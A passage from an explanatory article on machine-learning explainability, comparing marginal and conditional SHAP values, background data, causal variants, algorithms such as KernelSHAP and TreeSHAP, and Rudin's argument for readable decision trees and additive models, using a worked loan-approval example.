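In their other example, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,535 Americans with a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The conditional rule still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues regard this as a possible way to detect bias, since a model can still depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers have removed. Sundararajan and Najmi, who worry about audits, would regard the same result as a false alarm. Marginal values are better for checking whether a program uses race as an input. Conditional values can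 reveal that its outputs vary with race through other inputs, but not whether the developers intended this.

The case for the marginal rule is stronger when explaining a particular decision by a particular model, which is what a refused applicant usually wants. Chen and colleagues say the same of most uses of explainable AI. But the advantage is smallest where features are tightly linked, because the marginal values then depend heavily on impossible inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticizes both the marginal and fixed-baseline rules on these grounds, saying they emphasize the model's algebra too much relative to the statistics of the data.

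### Choosing whom to compare with

After choosing a rule, the analyst still has to choose the background data. The table below explains the same 0.9 for the applicant with all three features, using the marginal rule and the original model.

| Compared with | Base value | High income | Low debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| applicants with a high income | 0.7 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
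| one applicant with a low income, high debt and a short history | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Each row correctly answers a different question. The first explains why the applicant's output is above average. The second explains what distinguishes the applicant from other people with high incomes, so income gets no credit because they all have high incomes. The third, a fixed-baseline explanation, explains why the applicant's output differs from one particular person's.

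Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this flexibility to help people refused a loan. The analyst can choose a baseline that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that only things they can change receive attributions. Suppose a lender refuses someone with a low income, high debt and a short history, for whom the model's output is 0.1. If the baseline is a person with a high income, low debt and the same short history, the attributions are −0.6 for income, −0.2 for debt and 0 for history. This could be useful advice, but if everyone with a high income has a long history, the person in the baseline couldn't exist.

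Some common baselines are unrealistic for simpler reasons. Sarpong and Commey list all zeros and the population average among the usual choices. In the loan model, high income and long history are yes/no features that each average one half, and the model has no output for those values. When there is no natural reference point, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many baselines, which is the same as the marginal rule.

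### Bringing in causes

Other researchers have tried to resolve the conflict by adding information about which features cause which. In 2019, Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. If an analyst believes that high incomes lead to long credit histories, only the three orders that put income before history count. Under the conditional rule, averaging over them gives 0.33 to income, 0.17 to debt and nothing to history.

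If the analyst believed instead that long histories lead to high incomes, history would get the 0.33 and income would get nothing. The analyst can't tell from the data which belief is right, because the two features always match. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* describes this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. An analyst who knows the causal order can use it, but one who is guessing can produce a confident explanation that depends on a guess.

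*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that restricting the orders makes no difference under the marginal rule. This is true of a model that simply adds up a contribution from each feature, but not of the loan model, whose features interact. Putting income before history changes the loan model's marginal values from 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.33, 0.17 and 0.

*RelShap* (2026) deals with a narrower case, where the link between features is certain because one is computed from another. For instance, a lender might calculate an income band from an applicant's exact income and give the model both. In the paper's example, a linear model with two features, half the credit that the marginal rule gives to the computed feature moves to the feature it was computed from.

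*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the value function instead of the orders. It treats a known feature as though somebody had set it, and updates the features that it causes. If income affects credit history, setting a high income makes a long history more likely, but setting a long history doesn't affect income. The method can then split a feature's effect into a direct part, from the model's use of that feature, and an indirect part, through the other features it influences.

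One reviewer questioned the paper's premise in comments that NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, published alongside it. The reviewer understood why earlier versions of SHAP hide some features to see how the model behaves without them, but not why one should intervene on the features that remain. The method does suit someone who wants to know how raising an applicant's actual income would affect the prediction, including through the effect of income on credit history. To use it this way, the analyst needs a causal account of applicants' finances, which neither the model nor the background data can provide.

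## How SHAP values are computed

The loan model has three features, so a program can compute exact SHAP values from eight expected outputs, one for each combination of known features. Game theorists call each combination a coalition. Every added feature doubles the number of coalitions, because each existing coalition can include the new feature or leave it out. A model with M features has 2^M coalitions, which is 1,024 for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about 10^30 for 100.

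Each expected output is also an average over the background data, so with 20 features and 100 past applicants as that data, the marginal rule would take about 105 million runs of the model to explain one prediction. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, write that SHAP is hard to use because the expected outputs are hard to estimate and there are exponentially many of them to combine. Some algorithms handle both problems by sampling, which works for any model. Others use the structure of one kind of model to compute exact values quickly.

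### Permutation sampling

The simplest shortcut is to average over only some of the orders in which features can be added. For the loan applicant with a high income, low debt and a short history, the order income, debt, history gives +0.2 to income, +0.2 to debt and 0 to history. The reverse order gives +0.4 to income, +0.1 to debt and −0.1 to history. The averages of these two orders are +0.30, +0.15 and −0.05, which match the exact SHAP values computed from all six orders.

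This works because the loan model's features interact only in pairs. When two features interact, the one added second gets the credit for the interaction. Each feature in a pair is added second once across an order and its reverse, so averaging the two orders splits the credit equally, as averaging all the orders does.

The shortcut fails when three features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and the reference case meets none of them. In any order, the feature added last gets all the credit. Averaging an order and its reverse therefore gives one half each to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one, while the exact values are one third each. For such a model, the program has to sample more orders.

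A program can sample the background data and the feature order together. It starts from a randomly chosen past applicant and changes the features one at a time, in a random order, to the values of the applicant whose prediction it is explaining. It credits each feature with the resulting change in output. With M features, one draw takes M + 1 runs of the model, and the credits always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants.

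### Sampling error

Another set of random draws would give slightly different attributions. For the loan applicant, the size of this error can be calculated exactly:

| Feature | SHAP value | Standard deviation of one draw | 95% margin after 100 draws | 95% margin after 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income | +0.30 | 0.35 | ±0.07 | ±0.007 |
| low debt | +0.15 | 0.19 | ±0.04 | ±0.004 |
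| short history | −0.05 | 0.13 | ±0.03 | ±0.003 |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. After only 25 draws, the margin of error for credit history would be about ±0.05, as large as the attribution itself, so an analyst could not be confident that the short history had lowered the prediction.

Most of this error comes from sampling the past applicants rather than the orders. If the program averaged over all past applicants at every step and sampled only the orders, the standard deviation for income would fall from 0.35 to 0.08.

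An analyst should report the margin of error along with the attribution, for instance "high income: +0.30, 95% interval 0.23 to 0.37, from 100 draws", and state where the background data came from. If the intervals for two features overlap a lot, the analyst shouldn't present one as more important than the other without more draws.

If no simple formula gives the margin of error, the analyst can repeat the whole calculation and see how much the results vary. Lundberg and Lee did this for two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles.

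An interval of this kind reflects only the randomness of the draws. For instance, more samples would narrow the interval around a LIME value without moving it to the SHAP value. The interval also doesn't account for the choice between the marginal and conditional rules.

A small, fixed set of background data can hide sampling error, because repeating the calculation can give identical numbers every time, even though a different set of applicants would give different ones. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) report in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* that the SHAP package for Python accepts at most 100 background rows and silently uses only the first 100 of a longer list. In the loan model, the average output of 100 randomly chosen applicants has a standard error of about 0.03, so the base value could easily be 0.47 instead of 0.50. The first 100 rows might not even be a random sample, for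 example if the lender sorts its records by date. Repeating the calculation with several random backgrounds would show how much the choice of background matters.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions together by fitting an additive formula, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the best-fitting formula equal the Shapley values. For a coalition of s features out of M, the weight is:

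w = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

Here C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for a coalition of one feature, 1/8 for a coalition of two and 1/4 for a coalition of three. The weight formula divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full one, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the fitted formula must match the model exactly in those two cases, giving the base value for the empty coalition and the prediction for the full one.

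With three features, coalitions of one and of two all get a weight of 1/3, so the fit for the loan applicant is an ordinary least-squares problem with two fixed ends:

| Known about the applicant | Expected output | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 (fixed) |
| high income | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| low debt | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| short history | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| high income, low debt | 0.9 | 0.95 |
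| high income, short history | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| low debt, short history | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.9 (fixed) |

The fitted amounts are +0.30, +0.15 and −0.05. Among additive formulas with the same values at the two ends, these amounts give the smallest total squared error over the six rows in between. The remaining errors come from the interactions.

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 28 features, a coalition of one has about ten million times the weight of a coalition of 14. But there are about 40 million coalitions of 14 and only 28 of one, so the middle sizes together still affect the result. A program could therefore evaluate all the smallest and largest coalitions and sample from the rest.

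Using every coalition takes time proportional to 2^M + M³, where the M³ term is the time needed to solve the regression. Using only a sample of coalitions gives an estimate. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older Shapley sampling method for similar accuracy, because every run helps to estimate the Shapley values of all the features, while the older method estimates each feature's value separately. The advantage was greater when they also penalised formulas that used many features.

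### TreeSHAP

For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact SHAP values without going through the coalitions one by one. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the algorithm, and the 2018 paper developed it further.

It replaced a quicker method by Ando Saabas, which credits each test on an input's decision path with the resulting change in expected output. For the loan applicant, the Saabas method gives +0.2 to income and +0.2 to debt, because it uses only the order of the tests in the tree. Lundberg and colleagues show that this can lower a feature's credit when a model is changed to depend more on that feature. Suppose one model outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 for anyone else, and its tree tests for fever first. The Saabas method gives 20 to fever and 40 to the cough. A second model gives the same outputs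 plus 10 for anyone with a cough, and its tree tests for a cough first. The cough's Saabas credit falls to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

TreeSHAP starts with a simple recursion that finds the expected output for one coalition. At a test on a known feature, the program follows the applicant's branch. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.

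The loan model's tree tests income first, then debt for high incomes or credit history for low ones. Suppose we know only that the applicant has low debt. Income is unknown, so the program follows both branches with a weight of one half each. The high-income branch leads to 0.9 because debt is low. On the low-income branch, credit history is also unknown, so the result is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3. The expected output is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6, as in the table above.

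Running this recursion for every coalition takes time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any tree. TreeSHAP instead sends all the coalitions down the tree together and tracks what share of them reaches each leaf. It tracks the shares separately for each coalition size because a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends on its size. When a path reaches a new feature, the EXTEND step updates the shares. The UNWIND step removes a feature when the path tests it a second time, or to calculate what that feature added at a leaf.

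The result is a separate set of attributions for each leaf, which the program adds up:

| Leaf | Output | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income, low debt | 0.9 | +0.3375 | +0.3375 | 0 |
| high income, debt not low | 0.5 | +0.0625 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| low income, long history | 0.5 | −0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| low income, short history | 0.1 | −0.0375 | 0 | +0.0125 |
| **Total** | | **+0.30** | **+0.15** | **−0.05** |

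The applicant ends up in the first leaf, but the other leaves also matter because some coalitions don't rule them out. For example, learning that the applicant has a high income rules out the two low-income leaves, so those leaves contribute negatively to income's SHAP value.

A leaf adds nothing to a feature's SHAP value if the path to that leaf doesn't test the feature. So in a tree of depth D, each leaf involves at most D features, however many the model has. Removing each one takes up to D steps, so the total time for T trees with up to L leaves each is proportional to TLD². For an ensemble, the program adds up each feature's values from all the trees. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

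### The path-dependent and interventional versions

The recursion above is used in path-dependent TreeSHAP, which needs no background data because it uses the counts of training cases stored in the tree. These counts give the right averages when features are independent, but when features are correlated, the results can depend on how the tree's splits are arranged.

Suppose a model approves only applicants with both a high income and a long history. In the training data, 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a high income, and 10% have only a long history. If the tree tests income first, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives an approved applicant +0.45 for income and +0.15 for history. If the tree tests history first, the two numbers swap, although the model makes the same decisions. The marginal and conditional rules both give +0.30 to each feature.

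The path-dependent version fails here because it mixes the two rules. When the first test is on an unknown feature, the program splits applicants by their shares in the whole population, as the marginal rule does. Further down the tree, it uses shares among only the applicants who reached that point, as the conditional rule does. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that TreeSHAP does not correctly compute the conditional values it was meant to compute. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) acknowledges that the path-dependent version can give different explanations for equivalent trees, but says it remains the most widely used because it is efficient.

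Interventional TreeSHAP, which some papers call Background SHAP, follows the marginal rule. It compares the applicant with each background row separately, then averages the results. Nadel and Wettenstein describe four possibilities for each test on the path to a leaf:

- If only the applicant passes, the program can reach the leaf only when it knows the feature.
- If only the background row passes, the program can reach the leaf only when the feature is unknown.
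- If both pass, the feature makes no difference at this test.
- If neither passes, no coalition reaches the leaf.

A formula then gives the leaf's Shapley values. If p features must be known and q must be unknown, each of the p features gets the leaf's output divided by p × C(p + q, p). Each of the q features gets minus the output divided by q × C(p + q, q).

For instance, we can compare the loan applicant with someone who has a low income, high debt and a short history. The leaf for high income and low debt, with an output of 0.9, is reached only when both features are known, and it gives each +0.45. The leaf for high income and debt that isn't low, with an output of 0.5, is reached only when income is known and debt is unknown, and it gives +0.25 to income and −0.25 to debt. No coalition reaches the leaf for a long history, since neither person has one. The last leaf, with an output of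 0.1, is reached only when income is unknown, and it gives income −0.10. The totals are +0.60 for income, +0.20 for debt and 0 for history, which match the exact values for this comparison.

These values depend only on the model's outputs and the background data, so rearranging the tree doesn't change them. But they take a long time to compute. Explaining n applicants against m background rows originally took n × m comparisons.

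### Faster algorithms for trees

Many background rows pass and fail the same tests on the way to a leaf. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, counts the rows with each pattern once and reuses the result, instead of comparing every applicant with every background row. The running time then grows with the number of applicants plus the number of background rows, rather than with their product. PLTreeSHAP achieved this in 2023, but WOODELF was faster in Nadel and Wettenstein's tests.

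They tested it on records of computer network traffic with 127 features, using 100 trees of depth 6. They explained the predictions for about 3 million rows and used about 4.9 million rows as background data for the interventional version.

| Version | SHAP package | Best earlier algorithm on a CPU | WOODELF on a CPU | WOODELF on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| path-dependent | 51 minutes | 373 seconds | 96 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
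| interventional | 8 years (estimated) | 44 minutes | 162 seconds | 16 seconds |

The eight-year figure is an extrapolation because nobody could run the full calculation. An earlier path-dependent algorithm also ran on a GPU, a processor that does many similar calculations at once, and took 7.9 seconds. On a smaller fraud dataset, that earlier algorithm took 0.9 seconds, while WOODELF took 3.3.

WOODELF is less suitable for deep trees because part of its preparation grows as 3^D, where D is the tree's depth. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to 2^D, which lowers the figure from about 14 million to 33,000 at depth 15. The paper reports speed-ups of 33 times at depth 12 and 162 times at depth 15, and exact interventional SHAP values for trees up to depth 21.

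*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) speeds up the path-dependent version, reducing the time for one tree from LD² to LD by representing each leaf as a polynomial. Each feature on the path contributes one factor, and each coefficient of the product collects the coalitions of one size, so the program no longer has to track them separately. It can also add up the polynomials of neighbouring leaves before extracting any attributions. However, Wettenstein and colleagues note that rounding errors make this method unstable.

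Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses another formula for the Shapley value. It defines a feature's Shapley value as the feature's expected contribution when each other feature is known with probability p, independently of the rest, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the loan tree's first leaf, income's expected contribution is 0.225 × (1 + p), which averages 0.3375, as in the table of leaves.

For a tree, the contribution is a polynomial in p, so a program can find the average from a few well-chosen values of p. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) states that the result is exact if the number of values is at least half the number of different features on the path, so eight values are enough for paths with up to 16 features. Wettenstein and colleagues found that on deeper trees, eight values also gave results as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allowed, while ordinary TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth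 32.

They timed both methods on 12 models built with XGBoost, a widely used program for tree ensembles, explaining 1,000 rows for each model. On a CPU, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast. For an image model with 10,000 trees, the time fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds on a CPU and from 14.1 to 2.4 seconds on a GPU. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version to replace TreeSHAP. As with WOODELF, the researchers who built the algorithm also ran the comparison.

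Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values to separate the effects of pairs of features from those of single features. For the loan applicant, these values are +0.2 for income, +0.1 for debt and −0.1 for history individually, +0.1 for income and debt together, and +0.1 for income and history together. Ordinary SHAP values lose this information about interactions. The speed gains are greater for interaction values, which Quadrature-TreeSHAP computed up to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU.

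### When exact values are out of reach

TreeSHAP is fast because trees have a convenient structure that most other models lack. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, when features are independent, computing SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output.

One direction of the proof is simple. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, so subtracting them from the prediction gives the average output. In the other direction, the program computes the average output repeatedly, each time making the applicant's own feature values more likely by a different amount. These averages give a set of linear equations whose solution contains the totals needed for the Shapley formula. With M features, each attribution requires only about M such averages, not 2^M.

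The average output of a linear regression or a decision tree is easy to compute. For a tree, the program multiplies each leaf's output by the probability of reaching it and adds up the results. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing this average is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks that use the S-shaped sigmoid function. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, and researchers widely believe that no program can do that without its running time growing exponentially.

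SHAP values are hard to compute even for logistic regression, which people often consider a simple model, because its last step converts a weighted sum into a probability. If an analyst explains the weighted sum instead, the attributions are as easy to calculate as for any linear model.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions under which exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for yes/no models with independent features. The models are written as circuits of logical "and" and "or" operations. The parts joined by "and" must always use different features, and the parts joined by "or" must never be true together. Decision trees can be written this way because every input reaches exactly one leaf. Dropping either condition makes the problem #P-hard.

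A lender might approve anyone who has a high income and low debt, or who has a long credit history and a guarantor. An applicant could satisfy both rules, so we can't just add the rules' probabilities. Accounting for the overlap is easy with four features but hard with a long list of overlapping rules. Arenas and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a small percentage of the true SHAP value, even if each rule has at most two conditions. For rule lists of this general kind, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell which of two features has the larger SHAP value either.

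Sampling is still useful. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, the contribution from one random draw lies between −1 and 1. After 10,000 draws, the standard error is therefore at most 0.01, however many features there are. That is accurate enough to identify a large attribution, but not to measure one of 0.0001 or to rank two features with almost equal attributions.

Correlated features make conditional SHAP values hard to compute, even for trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing these values from the actual rows of a dataset is #P-hard, and conclude that no corrected version of TreeSHAP could compute them exactly in polynomial time. Interventional TreeSHAP avoids this problem by using the marginal rule.

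Because of these results, SHAP values for neural networks usually have to be approximated. Lundberg and Lee used KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples per explanation in their handwritten-digit experiment. They also proposed a faster method, Deep SHAP, which computes SHAP values for small components of a network and passes them backwards through the layers. It treats the features as independent and each component as linear, so more computing time would not remove its errors. Another option is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and apply TreeSHAP to the ensemble, but the values are then exact only for the ensemble.

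Arenas and colleagues cite an exception in which neural networks with binary values were converted into circuits that make exact SHAP values easy to compute. A hardness result describes how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't rule out exact values for a network with few inputs. Ten features require evaluating only 1,024 coalitions. The 21 loan facts that AlMarri and colleagues gave their language models would require about 2.1 million, with at least one model call for each.

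## Decision trees that make the prediction themselves

TreeSHAP explains a tree that already exists. A program builds such a tree from past cases by repeatedly splitting them into smaller groups, each time choosing the test that makes the outputs within the groups most alike. If the tree is short, a lender can use it to make predictions and read the reasons directly from it.

### Growing a tree

Suppose a lender knows the repayment probability for each of the eight kinds of applicant, but not the rule that produced those probabilities. The program starts with all eight kinds in one group and tries every available test. There is one test for each yes/no feature and, for a numerical feature such as income in dollars, one for each gap between neighbouring values in the data.

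To compare the tests, the program needs an impurity measure, which says how mixed a group is. For numerical outputs, the usual choice is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean:

variance = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

n is the number of cases in the group, yᵢ is the output for one case, and ȳ is the group's mean output. For all eight kinds of applicant together, the variance is 0.08.

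| First test | Variance if yes | Variance if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| low debt? | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| long history? | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The average weights each group by its size, and here the groups are the same size. Income gives the lowest average, so it becomes the first test. The program then repeats the search inside each group. Among applicants with a high income, testing debt cuts the variance from 0.04 to 0, while testing history leaves it at 0.04. Among applicants with a low income, testing history cuts the variance to 0, and testing debt leaves it unchanged. The result is the loan model's tree, with four leaves.

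When the outcomes are categories, such as repaid and defaulted, programs often use the Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group in category k. The result is the chance of mislabelling a random member of the group if we draw its label at random from the group. If the lender had 100 past applicants of each kind, and they had repaid at exactly the model's rates, the Gini impurity would start at 0.5. Testing income would lower it to 0.42, while testing debt or history would lower it only to 0.48, so the program would again choose income.

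This method is greedy, because it picks the best test at each step without checking what later tests could achieve. Suppose applicants repaid only when they had exactly one of two things, a high income or low debt. Testing income or debt alone would not help. If credit history happened to be weakly related to repayment in the sample, the program would test history first and then need to test income and debt on both sides. The tree would have eight leaves when four would be enough.

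A program that kept splitting until every leaf held one past applicant would fit chance patterns in its sample. Analysts therefore limit the tree's depth or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. Stopping as soon as no test helps is risky because, in the last example, the program might stop before its first split. A common alternative is to grow a large tree and then prune it, removing branches that add too little.

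One pruning rule picks the tree with the lowest sum of remaining variance and a fixed penalty per leaf. In the loan tree, removing either the debt test or the history test raises the average variance by 0.02. Once both are gone, removing the income test adds another 0.04. With a penalty below 0.02 per leaf, the lender keeps the whole tree. Between 0.02 and 0.04, the lender keeps only the income test, and above 0.04 the tree has no tests left and predicts 0.5 for every applicant.

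### Optimal sparse trees

Instead of choosing one test at a time, a program can search for the tree with the best overall balance of accuracy and size. Rudin writes the quantity to minimise as:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

A tree's size can be measured by its number of leaves. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Rudin says that greedy programs might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

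The drawback is computing time. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained trees with the optimal-tree method in Interpretable AI's commercial software. Training took 70 seconds per dataset on average and 2,310 seconds at most, while an older program called ITI averaged 0.1 seconds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and also found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

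### The decision path as an explanation

When a decision tree makes the prediction, the decision path is a faithful local explanation because it consists of exactly the steps the program took.

A path remains faithful however large the tree is, but a large tree is hard to understand as a whole. One of Izza and colleagues' trees had 9,969 nodes (tests and leaves) and included a path of length 48. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, which would make even this path too long to hold in mind. Rudin also points out that some large models made of logical rules can still give a short explanation for each case.

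Short paths can also mislead, because some of their tests may make no difference to the result. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose output is at least 0.5, which means anyone with a high income or a long history. A tree for this rule tests income, approves if it is high, and otherwise tests history. One approved applicant follows the path "low income, long history", but the low income is irrelevant because the lender approves everyone with a long history.

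SHAP values would show that the low income counted against approval, whereas someone reading this path might think it helped. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the base value is 0.75, the low income gets −0.125 and the long history gets +0.375.

Izza and colleagues call a feature on a path redundant if the rest of the path guarantees the same output whatever value that feature takes. Reordering the tests doesn't always remove the redundancy. If the lender's tree tested history first, the history test would be redundant for applicants with a short history and a high income. Izza and colleagues prove that when any one of m conditions is enough for approval, every tree that applies the rule correctly has a path with m tests, only one of which is needed to guarantee approval.

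Optimal sparse trees also contain redundant tests. One published tree, which classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe, has a path that checks that there is no X in the centre or the two left corners and that there is an X in both right corners. The tests on the right corners are enough to guarantee the prediction, so the other three are redundant. In the optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of paths had redundant tests. Across 67 datasets, the average was 32.1% of paths for Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% for ITI's.

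A deeper tree can be less accurate and have redundant tests on more of its paths. On one dataset about reoffending, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that a tree of depth 6 had 61% accuracy and redundant tests on 28% of its paths, while a tree of depth 15 had 51% accuracy and redundant tests on 53%.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving succinct explanations, but they also offer a fast remedy. A program drops each feature from the path in turn and leaves it out if no different prediction becomes possible. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI's trees. A path with redundant tests is still faithful, since the tree did run them, but a person who asks why usually wants to know what mattered, so a lender should remove those tests before showing anyone the path.

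A readable test can also be a proxy for something the tree doesn't test. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. A doctor could easily spot the problem if a tree tested for that word, but it is harder to spot when the test looks reasonable. For example, a path that predicts rearrest from age and past crimes alone accurately shows how the tree made its prediction. But both features correlate with race, and checking whether the predictions differ by race requires data on race.

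### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin's recommendation of readable models for high-stakes decisions rests on five main premises:

1. When the data have meaningful features, readable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes.
2. A post hoc explanation can't match the black box everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
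4. People find it hard to combine a black box's output with information that the model lacks.
5. Complicated systems lead to human error.

She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The point about imperfect explanations applies most directly to surrogates. If a surrogate matches the black box's predictions 90% of the time, it gives a different prediction in one case in ten, and the user may not know which cases those are. SHAP values aren't meant to reproduce the model, so the more relevant objection to them is that they leave out detail. Rudin gives the example of an image classifier whose highlighted pixels look essentially the same whether they are meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or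 "transverse flute".

Rudin supports the last two premises with the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to do that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. It also uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks had a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

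Some of these problems come from secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin says that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if the company published its formula. Judges could then see what the tool omits, but clerks would still have to enter 130 facts, so the typing errors are a reason to use fewer inputs.

The premise about accuracy matters most, because if black boxes predicted much better, some people would accept the other drawbacks. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Its error rates were similar to COMPAS's. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that three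 rules can match a tree ensemble.

Rudin's other examples are closer to that test. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by changing algorithms. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, readable models performed as well as black boxes with added explanations.

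She also gives a general reason to expect this. When data is limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed for a particular dataset.

### Accuracy compared

In 2001, Leo Breiman, who helped develop both decision trees and random forests, graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) compared single trees with random forests, which average many trees, on six medical datasets. The best tree from a large collection beat the random forest on two datasets and came close on a third. These trees averaged 56 nodes, so they were not especially easy to read. Trees chosen by the standard method did significantly worse.

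Recent support for Rudin comes mainly from a different kind of readable model, the explainable boosting machine. It adds up separate contributions from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features, and a person can plot each contribution. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430. The tree ensemble XGBoost scored the same, CatBoost, another tree ensemble, scored 0.8439, and TabICL, a recent neural model for tables, scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a GPU.

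The results are similar on more varied data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. On the 24 real datasets, the average AUC, the ranking measure from the LendingClub comparison, was 0.909 for LightGBM and about 0.908 for the explainable boosting machine. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an explainable boosting machine ranked above both XGBoost and a single decision tree on a collection of regression datasets.

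However, the explainable boosting machines in the 40-dataset comparison averaged 2,278 components on real data. The more compact models had between 94 and 140, and the two that the paper proposes scored an average of 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the leading models. A person can inspect any one chart in a model with thousands of components, but can't check the whole model as easily as a short tree.

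The best results on tabular data still tend to come from models that people cannot read. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, found that boosted trees remain strong and that neural networks have caught up when they get more computing time and analysts combine several versions of them. Combining different kinds of model improved results further. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which tests a newer neural model on TabArena, notes that the benchmark's 51 datasets were selected from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world data.

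Rudin's claim about accuracy is therefore well supported for additive models on many tabular datasets. The evidence is much weaker for trees short enough to read in full, so a lender would need to test such a tree against an ensemble on its own data.

### How much a tree changes with its data

When many models perform almost equally well, a simple one is likely to exist among them, but trees also become unstable, because a small change in the data can change which tree the program chooses. Suppose the lender leaves income out of the data and allows the tree only one test. Debt and history are then exactly tied, and one extra repaid loan could decide which the program chooses. An applicant with low debt and a short history would get a prediction of 0.6 from the tree that tests debt and 0.4 from the tree that tests history. Each path would correctly show how its tree reached the prediction,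 but both the prediction and the reason for it would depend on which tree was chosen.

*Boosted decision trees* (2022) warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree. With enough data, the trees perform equally well, but their paths can still differ.

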